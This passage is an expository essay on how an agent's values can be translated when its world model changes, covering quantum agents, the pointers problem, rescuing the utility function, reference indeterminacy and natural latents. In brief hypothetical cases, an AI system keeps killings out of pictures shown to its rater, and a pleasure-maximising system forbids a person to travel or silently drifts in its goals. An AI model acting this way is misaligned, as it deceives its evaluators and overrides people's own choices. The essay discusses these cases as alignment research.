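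He will also run into trouble with quantum bets. To find out what £40 is worth to her, he can look for a bet on £100 or nothing that she likes as much as £40. She will choose one in which the winning branches have a weight of 4/7, so on a scale where nothing is 0 and £100 is 1, he will give £40 a utility of about 0.57. From more bets like this he can work out that she should value a coin toss paying £40 or £100 at £70, but she actually values it at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = £58.

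No utility function over her own winnings fits all these choices, because her preferences are about the whole set of branches. The observer could blame the mismatch on carelessness, as the walker did with the gardener. But to describe her correctly, he needs to include the branches in his model of her, even if he doesn't believe in them.

### Agents with different rules for the same numbers

DeBrota and Love (2021), in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*, simulate agents that differ in their physics but have the same theory of rational choice. The paper starts from QBism, an interpretation in which a quantum state represents one agent's expectations about the results of its own actions. Each agent assigns probabilities to the outcomes of a "reference" measurement, then works out its expectations for every other measurement using a rule that DeBrota and Love call a physical postulate.

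For a spin-½ particle, a suitable reference measurement has four results. Let $p(i)$ be the probability of result $i$, and let $R(j|i)$ be the probability that some other measurement gives $j$ after the reference measurement has given $i$. If we skip the reference measurement and go straight to the other one, a classical agent and a quantum agent expect result $j$ with probabilities

$$q_C(j) = \sum_i p(i)\,R(j|i), \qquad q_Q(j) = \sum_i \bigl(3p(i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)R(j|i).$$

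The classical agent assumes that the particle already has one of the four properties, so the reference measurement would only reveal which one. The quantum agent rejects this assumption.

Suppose a particle is z-up. Two of the reference results then have a probability of 0.394 each, and the other two have 0.106 each. The z measurement gives "up" with probability 0.789 after either of the first two results and 0.211 after either of the others. The classical rule gives "up" a probability of 2/3, and the quantum rule gives it 1. In the quantum calculation, the last two results each get a weight of −0.183. This negative weight is harmless because nobody has performed the reference measurement.

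The quantum agent would pay almost £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if z is up. If the classical agent assumes that the quantum agent shares its rule as well as its reference probabilities, it will think the ticket is worth only 67p and conclude that the quantum agent likes "up" for its own sake. Comparing their probabilities for the reference measurement wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they are the same.

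In the simulations, two agents repeatedly send each other particles prepared according to their current beliefs. Each measures what it receives and updates its beliefs with Bayes' theorem. In one set of runs, a quantum agent called Quinn interacts with Clark, a classical agent who knows only about z-spin. Over 100 exchanges, their beliefs about z-spin move together, but Clark never forms a view about x-spin because his model doesn't contain it.

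Quinn also interacts with Clara, who knows about all four reference results but rejects the quantum rule. Their average beliefs seem to approach each other in some runs, but Clara's beliefs remain much more spread out than Quinn's because the classical rule makes each of her measurements less informative. When DeBrota and Love give her hypothetical measurements that no quantum device could perform, her beliefs become sharper, but not as sharp as Quinn's.

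DeBrota and Love ran each kind of simulation only three times, and they had to restrict Clara's beliefs to those that some quantum state could match, because Quinn's rule could otherwise have given real results negative probabilities. Quinn and Clara value all results equally, so the simulations show whether their beliefs converge but don't test a translation of preferences.

Another simulation shows how a small preference can affect what an agent learns. Alice and Bob are both quantum agents who can measure x, y or z. Bob assigns a utility of 1.02 to "z down", 0.98 to "z up" and 1 to everything else. If he thinks "up" is even slightly more likely than "down", measuring z has an expected utility below 1, so he measures something else. In all three runs he soon stopped measuring z, and his beliefs about it stayed vague. He stopped because he mildly preferred "down" and early evidence had made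 "up" seem more likely, but someone watching him could easily conclude that he disliked z measurements or had no interest in z.

### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start with the same probabilities and then receive different information, they can't have common knowledge that they disagree about an event's probability. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues examine what happens to this theorem if some of the underlying probabilities are negative, like the −0.10 in the spin example. They still require every observable event to have a probability between 0 and 1.

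In their example, four states have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, −1/4 and 1/2, and an event consists of the first, third and fourth states. Suppose the first state is the true one. Alice learns exactly that, so she gives the event a probability of 1. Bob learns only that the true state is one of the first three, which have a total probability of 1/2. The event includes the first and third states, whose probabilities cancel, so he gives it a probability of 0. Alice is therefore certain that the event is true and that Bob is certain it is false.

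With ordinary probabilities, agents can't have common knowledge of a disagreement. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this remains true when probabilities can be negative. But agents can then have common certainty of a disagreement, where being certain of something means assigning it a probability of 1 rather than having information that rules out every alternative. Common certainty of a disagreement becomes impossible if each agent could use ordinary probabilities to interpret an announcement of the other's certainty, even if neither makes one.

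Quantum systems apparently never produce common certainty of disagreement. Brandenburger and colleagues report an earlier proof of this, which also shows that it could arise in hypothetical systems with correlations stronger than quantum theory allows. They note that Andrei Khrennikov and Irina Basieva reached a different conclusion using an approach in which the observers themselves reason in a quantum-like way.

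The positive results give two quantum agents some reason to expect that they can settle their differences about a particle, but they give Quinn and Clara much less. The theorems assume that both agents start with the same set of states, assign them the same initial probabilities, and update those probabilities by the same rule. AIXI-atomic doesn't meet even the first condition, because it has no state for the universe we live in.

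### Quantum mathematics for human minds

Some psychologists and economists use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe people's judgements, even about entirely classical things. In *Our (represented) World*, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Dubois (2015) consider someone trying to understand a government agency. She can look at it in terms of its staff and their qualifications, or in terms of who is responsible for which decisions. In their model, her mental picture is an arrow like the electron's spin state, and the two perspectives can be incompatible in the way that x and z are, so that when she adopts one, she loses the definite picture she had from the other.

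Suppose her perspectives are related in the same way as x and z. She is sure that the staff are well qualified, then works out who is responsible for what, and then considers the staff again. In the model, she now has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching her original conclusion. An observer who asked her about the staff before and after would get inconsistent answers, and might suspect that she was careless or had changed her mind about what she wanted.

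The agency's staff have definite qualifications throughout. As Lambert-Mogiliansky and Dubois emphasise, the numbers that relate two perspectives in their model describe her mind and needn't reflect anything in the world. The Kochen–Specker theorem gives no reason to doubt that "the staff are well qualified and the right people are responsible" is either true or false. If she wants both, her goal can be translated in the ordinary way into a model of the agency, even if she can't keep both halves in mind at once.

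## Which translation keeps what the agent cared about

If the woman studying the government agency wants it to have well-qualified staff, her goal is about the agency, not her current picture of it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values are like this, which makes them hard to communicate to an agent with a different world model. He wants other people to be happy, including people he will never meet, and believing that they are happy wouldn't satisfy him. But happiness is a latent variable in his model. Another model may contain no such variable, and then it isn't clear what "actually happy" refers to.

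Wentworth works with an idealised human who has a causal model with variables $X$ and chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(A = a)\,],$$

the expected utility if the agent sets its action $A$ to $a$. Very few of the variables are observations, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The utility $u(X)$ therefore depends mostly on latent variables, and the agent may never learn its true value. Suppose we pay someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We want the names to be on it, but if someone removes the plaque at the last minute, we may never find out.

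The agent doesn't estimate most of these variables. A mind has to model a world much larger than itself, so Wentworth supposes that it stores rules for generating details and works out only those it needs. If utility is a sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent can ignore every other term. It can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about him. For the same reason, its choices give us no evidence of how much it values him.

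The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means here. Trees look promising because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Ghosts probably correspond to nothing. To serve someone who values happy ghosts, a helper could adopt that person's model, which makes bad predictions, or keep its own, in which the person's utility function $u$ has no input.

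Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a mass killing happens in 10 per cent of the worlds, the pictures reveal it half the time, and he gives a world −100 when he sees a killing and 0 otherwise. The average rating is −5. An AI system could raise it to 0 by preventing the killings or by keeping them out of the pictures. If he knew about every killing, his average rating would be −10, and hiding them wouldn't change that.

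### Things nobody will find out

Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that people care about what they can't observe. One said he wants his friend to be happy, and not just to seem happy, because he would eventually discover the pretence and be upset. On this view, he cares about his present and future estimates of his friend's happiness. The plaque is a good test because a deception about it might never be discovered. Most of us would still pay extra for an honest engraver, although the objector could say we are paying for the pleasure of believing the engraver.

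Behaviour alone can't settle this, as a reply in the discussion shows. Let $o$ be what the agent observes, and define

$$u'(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid o, a\,].$$

An agent that cares only about observations and its own actions, and values them by $u'$, will make the same choices as the original agent until the model changes, which is when we need a translation. Suppose a friend's happiness is worth 1 and a smile means that she is happy with probability 0.9. Both agents then value a smile at 0.9. If they learn that half her smiles are false, the original agent lowers the value to 0.5, while the agent that cares only about observations and actions keeps it at 0.9.

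Other readers thought ghosts were easy to deal with. If someone wants any ghosts that exist to be happy, a helper who finds no ghosts has nothing to do. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the pointers problem, responded with the harder case of a belief system that justifies almost everything by its effect on dead ancestors. Suppose a man feeds his neighbours because it pleases the ancestors. If we read his goal conditionally and there are no ancestors to please, he should stop caring whether his neighbours eat. He might well reject that conclusion, even though it follows from his stated goal.

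### Hypotheses that come with their own translation

In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy thought the problem was similar to de Blanc's and that the post overlooked that people learn. A learning agent starts with many hypotheses about the world, so its utility function has to apply to all of them.

Her proposal begins with an "ontological model", which has a set of states $S_{ont}$ and a reward $r$ for each. The model is deliberately vague, giving a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state and action, instead of just one. Every hypothesis the agent considers must refine this model. Each hypothesis has its own states $S$ and an interpretation map $\iota: S \to S_{ont}$, which must match the starting states and respect the permitted transitions. The reward in the hypothesis is then $r \circ \iota$. De Blanc used the same composition, but here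 each hypothesis already includes its map.

Suppose the ontological model contains only warm and cold rooms, and allows a fire to warm a room with any probability between 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis explains heat as a fluid that flows out of the burning logs, and another explains it as particles moving faster. Each hypothesis has to specify which of its states count as warm, and its fires must warm rooms with a probability in that range. The evidence can then favour the particle hypothesis without changing the agent's goal.

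This removes the crisis, but it doesn't determine which translation is right. Two hypotheses can contain the same particles and make the same predictions, yet have different interpretation maps. No observation will favour one over the other, so the agent has to choose between them using its initial probabilities. Kosoy leaves open what we can expect an agent to learn given such ambiguities.

### Rescuing heat

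Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for choosing between translations. If X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X, unless we have a particular reason not to. In its main example, people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and picturing particles flying about gives nobody a warm feeling.

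According to Arbital, when we learn that heat is the motion of particles, we should say that warm water contains just as much heat as before and that we now know what heat is, rather than despair and say that there was never any heat, only particles that trick our nerves. Heat still exists, just as a sock is still a sock even though it consists of threads.

Physics shows only that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe. To conclude that nothing is warm in the way that matters, the despairing person needs the further premise that only basic heat can be valuable. That premise is a value judgement, though he appears to be reporting a fact about physics. It is also strange to demand that heat be basic, since we had no reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the mental pictures we were born with.

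We can express both reactions as maps. The rescuer's map sends states with fast-moving particles to "warm". The despairing person's map sends every state to "no heat", so every state gets the same utility. De Blanc's procedure would reject the second map because thermometers would read cold in a world without heat, and ours often don't. This won't persuade someone who thinks that only basic heat matters, because he already agrees about what the thermometers show.

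Arbital admits that coherence can't decide the matter either. A confused person could become an agent that has no feelings about warmth and doesn't want any, or one that feels about moving particles the way people used to feel about warmth. Both agents are consistent, and neither wants to become the other. The argument for rescue, addressed to the person who is still confused, is that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. That is a good reason for anyone who still has the feelings, but someone who has lost them has no reason to accept it.

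The default also requires us to decide what X was. Suppose people believed heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that they valued the fluid. The closest thing to caloric might turn out to be electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and translating that. Similarly, someone who equates goodness with God's will and then loses his faith could look for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the feelings about right and wrong that the doctrine had organised.

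It isn't always clear how far to go back from a moral belief to the feelings behind it. Arbital describes Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body keeps exchanging atoms with the air, which belongs to everyone. Her belief didn't depend on any mistake about atoms, so she may want to carry it over whole. Many of the moral theories people invent are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to go back to the original feelings. But the conviction that everyone has rights may have grown partly out of beliefs about souls that Arbital regards as false, and few of us would want to lose it.

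### Chillies, carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The default works best when the old thing has a single successor. But suppose people had valued the heat of chillies along with the heat of fires. The particles in a chilli at room temperature don't move unusually. It feels hot because it contains a chemical that acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. We could value both kinds of heat, or only the heat of fires. We could also value whatever excites the receptor. That would cover both, but we would then value heat for its effect on our nerves and not as a feature of the world outside. All three choices are compatible with everything we know about chillies.

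The diamond-making agent faces a similar decision about carbon-14. Before it knew about neutrons, whether carbon-14 counted would have made almost no difference to what it did, because only about one in a trillion carbon atoms on Earth is carbon-14. Now the decision may matter a great deal. Neutrons can turn ordinary nitrogen into carbon-14, so if carbon-14 counts, the agent has a reason to treat the air as raw material. Carbon-14 also decays back into nitrogen, with half of it gone in about 5,700 years. The agent therefore has to decide whether diamond that decays is worth as much as diamond that lasts, a question that couldn't arise while it thought atoms were permanent.

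A translation map like de Blanc's could treat a diamond made of carbon-14 as a lottery and give it a value of, say, one half. Arbital recommends against optimising for a mixture of possible interpretations as if the agent were merely uncertain which was true. Asking the programmers would be better, especially when the interpretations call for different plans, though the programmers would then have to make the value judgement.

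For chimpanzees, we can write down exactly what the old values leave open. Arbital describes them as capable of empathy and of planning towards a goal, but not of recursive language, in which phrases fit inside other phrases. Suppose we try to rebuild the category "person" by giving these three abilities the weights $w_e$, $w_p$ and $w_l$. A typical adult has all three and is worth 1, and a stone has none and is worth 0. All this tells us is that

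$$w_e + w_p + w_l = 1.$$

A chimpanzee is worth $1 - w_l$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much we care about language.

We can also draw on judgements about newborn babies. Most people value babies as much as adults even though babies can't speak or plan, so most people can't be adding up present abilities. People may instead be counting the abilities a baby will develop, or the fact that it is human. But chimpanzees will never develop recursive language and aren't human, so whichever of these we include in the category determines how much a chimpanzee is worth.

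A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the problem arises only from writing a goal by hand in terms of a particular physics, and that a system that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to find programmers under a new theory. This seems right about programmers and ordinary diamonds, which people can point at. It doesn't help with carbon-14, because the diamonds the system learned from would have contained almost none. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, makes the related point that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want.

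### Rabbits, names and emeralds

Philosophers of language have a parallel dispute about whether anything settles what our words refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes its best-known example. W. V. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. When a rabbit runs past, one of them says "gavagai". She tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether he agrees. "Rabbit" fits his answers, but so do "undetached part of a rabbit" and "time-slice of a rabbit", meaning a rabbit at a single moment. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. This thesis, the inscrutability of reference, is famous but "by no means universally accepted", according to *The Indeterminacy of Translation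 and the Inscrutability of Reference* (2020).

Even if Quine is right that we can't determine whether "gavagai" means rabbits or rabbit parts, we may still be able to know most of what the speaker values. Suppose he wants there to be as many gavagai as possible. If every rabbit has 20 parts, counting parts instead of rabbits multiplies all his utilities by 20, which leaves his preferences unchanged. The two translations would give different preferences only when injured rabbits are missing parts.

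Time-slices make more difference. Suppose he can have one rabbit that lives for eight years or four rabbits that live for one year each. He should take the four if he is counting rabbits. If he is counting slices, one for each day, he should take the single rabbit, which gives him 2,920 slices instead of 1,460. But his choice would then be evidence of what he values. If he takes the long-lived rabbit, we can describe what he values as slices, or as rabbits weighted by lifespan. Both descriptions rank the outcomes the same way, and we only need to know that ranking to help him.

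Hilary Putnam argued that reference could be far more disordered than this without changing the truth of any sentence. One way to show it is with a permutation $\pi$, a rule that swaps objects around. We reinterpret each name so that it refers to $\pi(a)$ instead of $a$, and each predicate so that it applies to the set $\pi(P)$ instead of $P$. Then

$$\pi(a) \in \pi(P) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad a \in P,$$

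so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so do the sentences we build from them.

Suppose $\pi$ swaps Ann and Ben, so that "Ann" refers to Ben, and "happy" applies to Ben exactly when Ann is happy. If someone wants "Ann is happy" to be true, a helper who uses this interpretation in every possible situation will still have to make Ann happy. But if the helper applies the permutation only to the names and leaves "happy" unchanged, they will make Ben happy instead.

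Putnam's argument is therefore less of a problem for values than for reference, provided that a utility function depends on which statements are true and we translate all the statements together. But it does mean that we can't determine what a word refers to by adding more description, because the words in the description can be reinterpreted too.

We should worry about interpretations that fit all of an agent's past choices equally well but rank future outcomes differently. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things until some time $t$ and to blue things afterwards. Suppose that, before $t$, a collector has only ever bought green emeralds. She might want green stones, or she might want grue ones, in which case she will want blue stones after $t$. Her purchases so far fit both goals.

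Lewis answered Putnam with a principle that others call reference magnetism: among the interpretations that fit, the right one assigns the most natural properties to our words. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, and Lewis took it as a basic fact that some classes of things are natural. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle also favours rabbits over undetached rabbit-parts, although Lewis had earlier been willing to leave open the choice between rabbits and their time-slices.

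Lewis's principle gives the right answer about almost any real collector, but it is less helpful in harder cases. Atoms with six protons form a natural class, but so do atoms with six protons and six neutrons, so naturalness alone may not tell us which class to choose. The principle would probably have us keep fires and drop chillies, but someone who loved both might refuse. The boundary of our species is tidier than any list of mental abilities, but that is a poor reason to care less about a chimpanzee. People also value things that belong to no natural class, such as family heirlooms. Even if Lewis was right about what words mean, it doesn't follow that we should value whatever our words refer to.

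### Who gets to choose

Wentworth hopes for a general method of matching the variables of two models. He thinks one probably exists, especially if different minds tend to form the same natural abstractions. The method should be able to report when a variable has no match, as with ghosts, instead of returning a wrong one. He agrees with Demski that someone still has to decide what to do in those cases.

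Demski thinks we shouldn't impose a solution from outside, because the agent has preferences about how to handle a mismatch. He points out that an ideally rational agent would want a helper to use her beliefs as well as her utilities. If the helper believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese and she does not, it will make plans she has good reason to distrust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she trusts the way the helper learns, her initial beliefs will lead her to accept its conclusions, so she loses nothing by having it start from those beliefs.

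Kosoy accepts this but asks how a helper with the same beliefs as the person could do any better if the person already acts almost as well as possible given those beliefs. Kosoy answers that the helper can observe and do things the person can't. For example, it can run programs on a computer, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

People's beliefs are often bad, so Demski wants an AI system to use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection rather than copy the ones they have. He also wants it to learn from how people think one should respond when something they valued turns out not to exist, a situation they have had a lot of practice handling.

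That answer works only if reflection leads to a definite result. Wei Dai questioned this in the comments on his 2012 post about the coin-collecting robot that crashed after its upgrade. When mathematicians argue, they seem to be approximating an ideal system of reasoning that gives the same answer whatever order the arguments come in. Dai isn't sure that moral reasoning is like this. Someone who first hears the case for rescuing heat may go on valuing warmth, while someone who first hears that there is nothing but particles may stop, and each may approve of the result. If so, reflection leaves open the same choice that coherence did.

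A third possibility is that nobody has to choose a translation. In an informal typology of ontological crises, Stuart Armstrong ranks what might happen to an AI system when translation fails. A system that can no longer understand the world at all would be harmless, but this is very unlikely because the system's own discoveries probably caused the crisis. Armstrong's worst case is a system whose new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change.

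His example is a system that maximises pleasure over time and then discovers relativity. At the speeds people knew before, it made practically no difference whether the system measured time by clocks on Earth or by a person's own clock. But at 87 per cent of the speed of light, a traveller ages about one year for every two that pass on Earth. Suppose someone has 50 happy years left to live. If the system measures her pleasure by clocks on Earth, it can stretch those years to 100 by sending her on a fast journey. If it measures her pleasure by her own clock and cares only about the next 50 years on Earth, the journey would cut her pleasure to 25 years, and the system might forbid her to travel.

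A commenter replied that the kind of AI system Armstrong had in mind would never go through a crisis. If its beliefs and utility function use the same fixed ontology, it can't abandon that ontology. It will either grow more and more confused or explain the new evidence in terms of the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does with its imagined computer. Its utility function applies exactly as before, so it has nothing to translate. The commenter added that the function may no longer match reality as its designers intended. In that case the designers still have a translation problem, which the system doesn't recognise.

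### Two vocabularies in one person

Kosoy's proposal assumes that an agent has one basic vocabulary for its values. In a separate exchange, Demski doubted that people do. He imagined someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of hippies. In the economic ontology, only individuals have utility, they care only about their own pleasure, and the market sets an exchange rate between their utilities. In the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength.

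Taking a weighted average of the two outlooks' utilities gives a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose a music festival is worth 10 to the economist in her and −3 to the hippie. With equal weights the average is 3.5, so she should hold the festival. But the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, so we could multiply all the hippie's utilities by 10, and the average would become −10. Demski's own objection is that the two outlooks are largely about different things, so they aren't rival hypotheses to average over. He thinks reconciling them takes philosophical work that might never be finished, and that her values may therefore never settle into a function of any fixed set of things.

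Kosoy asked why we should want to reconcile them. She considers her proposal a good first account of ideal agents and sees no reason to expect a mathematical principle to merge economics with hippie philosophy. People are only partly coherent. An AI system should represent them as having preferences that change over time and learn how the changes happen.

A record of how preferences change would be useful for prediction. A helper might learn from it that people who take an economics course tend to care less about energy afterwards. But the helper couldn't decide from that record alone whether to serve the preferences a student had before the course or the ones she has now. Demski's unfinished philosophical work is partly an attempt to say which changes are improvements.

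Dai thinks people mostly manage without translating their preferences. They keep their everyday ontology and their old values, and use physics only for particular calculations. A doctor can use chemistry to choose a painkiller while still thinking of her patient as a person in pain, and she never has to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai calls this clever, but he doubts it would still work in a future where people exist in vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

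It is hard to find a case in which people have done more than this. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* offers a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai disagrees, because a world of oneself, other people and matter is the believer's old world with zero gods in it. A commenter objected that someone who derives every duty from God's will would lose all of them at once. Dai replied that he doubted anyone's values had that structure, whatever they professed. If he is right, former believers carry on because they had always cared about other things too, and those things are still part of the world they now believe in.

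## When two agents' concepts are bound to correspond

It would help to know in advance which concepts will survive a change of world model, as the concept of other people does when someone loses their religious faith. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a latent variable in one agent's model must be a function of the latent variables in another's, even if the two agents think about the world quite differently.

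### Two hundred flips of a coin

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Someone picks a coin and flips it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible sequence of results. Alice's model contains the coin's bias as a latent variable, and we don't know what Bob's contains.

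The two batches are related, since an afternoon with many heads usually follows a morning with many heads. In Alice's model the bias explains this completely, so once we know the bias, the morning's results don't help us predict the afternoon's. A latent variable that makes the observations independent in this way is called a mediator. We assume that Bob has a mediator too, though it may look nothing like Alice's.

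Either batch alone is also enough to reveal the bias. If we guess that the coin favours whichever side lands up more often in a batch, we will be wrong about once in 75 billion tries. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a "redund" if each observation alone determines it.

Bob's mediator therefore has to contain the bias. Suppose one of its values were compatible with both kinds of coin. Given that value, the batches are independent, so the morning batch would sometimes look like it came from one kind of coin and the afternoon batch like it came from the other. But Bob agrees with Alice that this practically never happens. Apart from negligible exceptions, each value of his mediator must be compatible with only one kind of coin.

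Bob may never have thought about bias. His mediator could be the number of heads in the morning, since the order of the morning's flips adds nothing to a prediction about the afternoon. We can still tell the bias by checking whether the number is above 50. Or he might keep track of which machine in the factory made the coin, if each machine makes only one kind of coin. If several machines make the same kind, Alice can't work out the machine from the bias, so we can translate only from Bob's model to hers.

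### The theorem and its converse

A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and a redund. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let $H(\Lambda'|\Lambda)$ be the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$. It is 0 if $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, and 1 bit if $\Lambda'$ is the answer to a yes-or-no question and $\Lambda$ gives no clue to it. Let $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$ be the information that two observations still give about each other once we know $\Lambda$. Then

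$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|X_1) + H(\Lambda'|X_2).$$

Any information in $\Lambda'$ that $\Lambda$ does not determine must either still be shared by the two observations given $\Lambda$ or be missing from at least one of them. If the first term is at most $\epsilon_{med}$ and each of the others is at most $\epsilon_{red}$, the total is at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$, which is Wentworth and Lorell's bound. They prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it in a few lines using only standard facts about information.

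For our coin, $\epsilon_{med}$ is 0 and $\epsilon_{red}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ bits. Bob's mediator therefore leaves at most about $10^{-10}$ bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a harder case, in which the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask whether most of the first batch landed heads. The second batch usually gives the same answer, but it may not if the coin is nearly fair, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is at most 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, which makes one of the error terms 0.

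They also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use the morning's results, which trivially make the two batches independent because nothing about the morning is left to predict, or he could use the afternoon's. Each batch must therefore determine Alice's latent. Redundancy is thus necessary as well as sufficient, and in this sense the conditions are the most general ones.

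The converse is about guarantees that hold for every possible Bob. If we know something about the actual Bob, such as that he grew up in the same town as Alice, he may well share concepts of hers that fail the test. The converse also has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. As a reader points out under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a "latent" that always has the value 7 is a function of everything Bob could believe, but it explains nothing.

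Translating preferences requires only one direction of the theorem. Alice's concept need only be a redund, provided Bob's is a mediator. Suppose Alice cares only whether the coin favours heads, and Bob, who has watched the morning's flips, tells her how many came up heads. She can then work out the answer without having seen any flips. If both concepts are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in their names.

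### Where natural latents occur

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some feature of one always equals some feature of the other, and they are otherwise unrelated. An example is two letters that name the winner of the same prize but have nothing else in common. Most pairs of observations have no exact natural latent, and the interesting cases involve approximate ones.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in two well-separated portions are nearly independent. Anyone who predicts both portions equally well and can explain why they are related must therefore have something from which we can calculate the temperature. This is another reason to be optimistic about de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region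 at a certain temperature. Decoherence also helps, because it leaves copies of information in a room's surroundings that let many separate observations reveal the same fact.

The theorem is less helpful for entangled particles. Suppose two experimenters each receive one particle of an entangled pair and choose a direction in which to measure its spin. John Bell proved in 1964 that quantum theory predicts correlations between their results that no latent variable can explain, if the variable's value doesn't depend on their choices and neither choice affects the other experimenter's result. For any one pair of measurements, either result can serve as a mediator, but no classical latent works for all pairs of measurements at once.

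A process that changes over time can have a natural latent if something about it almost never changes while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. The first state and a much later one then share only the part that stayed the same.

How we group the observations also matters. A die's bias is hardly a redund over 1,000 single rolls, since we can learn very little about it from one roll. If we treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another, each gives nearly the same estimate. For the theorem to apply, Alice and Bob must agree to divide the evidence in some such way.

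### Concepts with no guarantee

Suppose the factory's coins land heads either 49 or 51 per cent of the time. The bias is still a mediator, but guessing it from a batch of 100 flips is wrong about 42 per cent of the time. If Bob's mediator is the number of heads in the morning, we can't recover the bias from it, although he and Alice still agree about every sequence. With 90,000 flips in each batch, the chance of error falls to about one in a billion and the guarantee holds again. So whether a concept is safe depends on both the concept and which observations the agents agree about.

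More flips don't always help. Suppose Alice's latent contains both the bias and the name of the worker who stamped the coin. The latent is still a mediator, because it includes the bias, but no number of flips will reveal the name. Bob can predict the flips just as well without any notion of a worker. If Alice collects coins that her grandfather stamped, the theorem doesn't guarantee that her goal has an equivalent in Bob's model.

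Psychologists face this problem when they use factor analysis, which explains people's scores on several tests by a few hidden factors such as verbal ability. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) treats this method as a minimal model of how neural networks learn representations. He describes how the factors remain indeterminate even when we know how many there are and have chosen how to orient them.

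Suppose one factor explains four test scores, and its correlation with each score is 0.6. Together, the scores account for 69 per cent of the variation in the factor. We can split the factor into a part that the scores predict and a leftover part that is unrelated to them. If we reverse the sign of the leftover part, the new version of the factor has the same relation to the scores as the original and explains them equally well. But the correlation between the two versions is only 0.38. If Alice wants to hire people who are high on one version and Bob uses the other, they could disagree about many candidates while agreeing about every test result. With 100 such tests, the correlation between the two versions would rise to 0.97.

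### Noisy latents and nearly equal predictions

A coin's bias that can take any value between 0 and 1 is not strictly a redund, because no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition that allows such latents, which they call stochastic. It requires only that once we have seen one batch of flips, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the latent. But the translation guarantee it gives is weaker and more awkward to state.

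They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. For example, a rounded-off version of the bias might be a deterministic latent of this kind. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but it contained an invalid step. Alfred and Jeremy write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the error after about 20 hours of working through the proof, which they had hoped to improve.

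A year later, Lorell reported success in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write a proof for Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers two observations with any finite number of possible values. He declined to put it into prose because it is so unpleasant to read, but another researcher who had written out the conjecture independently confirmed that it proves the intended statement.

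The constant in the new proof was 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed one. Contributors have since reduced it to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than about 1.95. The result is reassuring in principle, but a constant of 96 makes it weak in practice. If the errors of a stochastic latent add up to 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the errors of the deterministic one add up to at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information in a yes-or-no concept.

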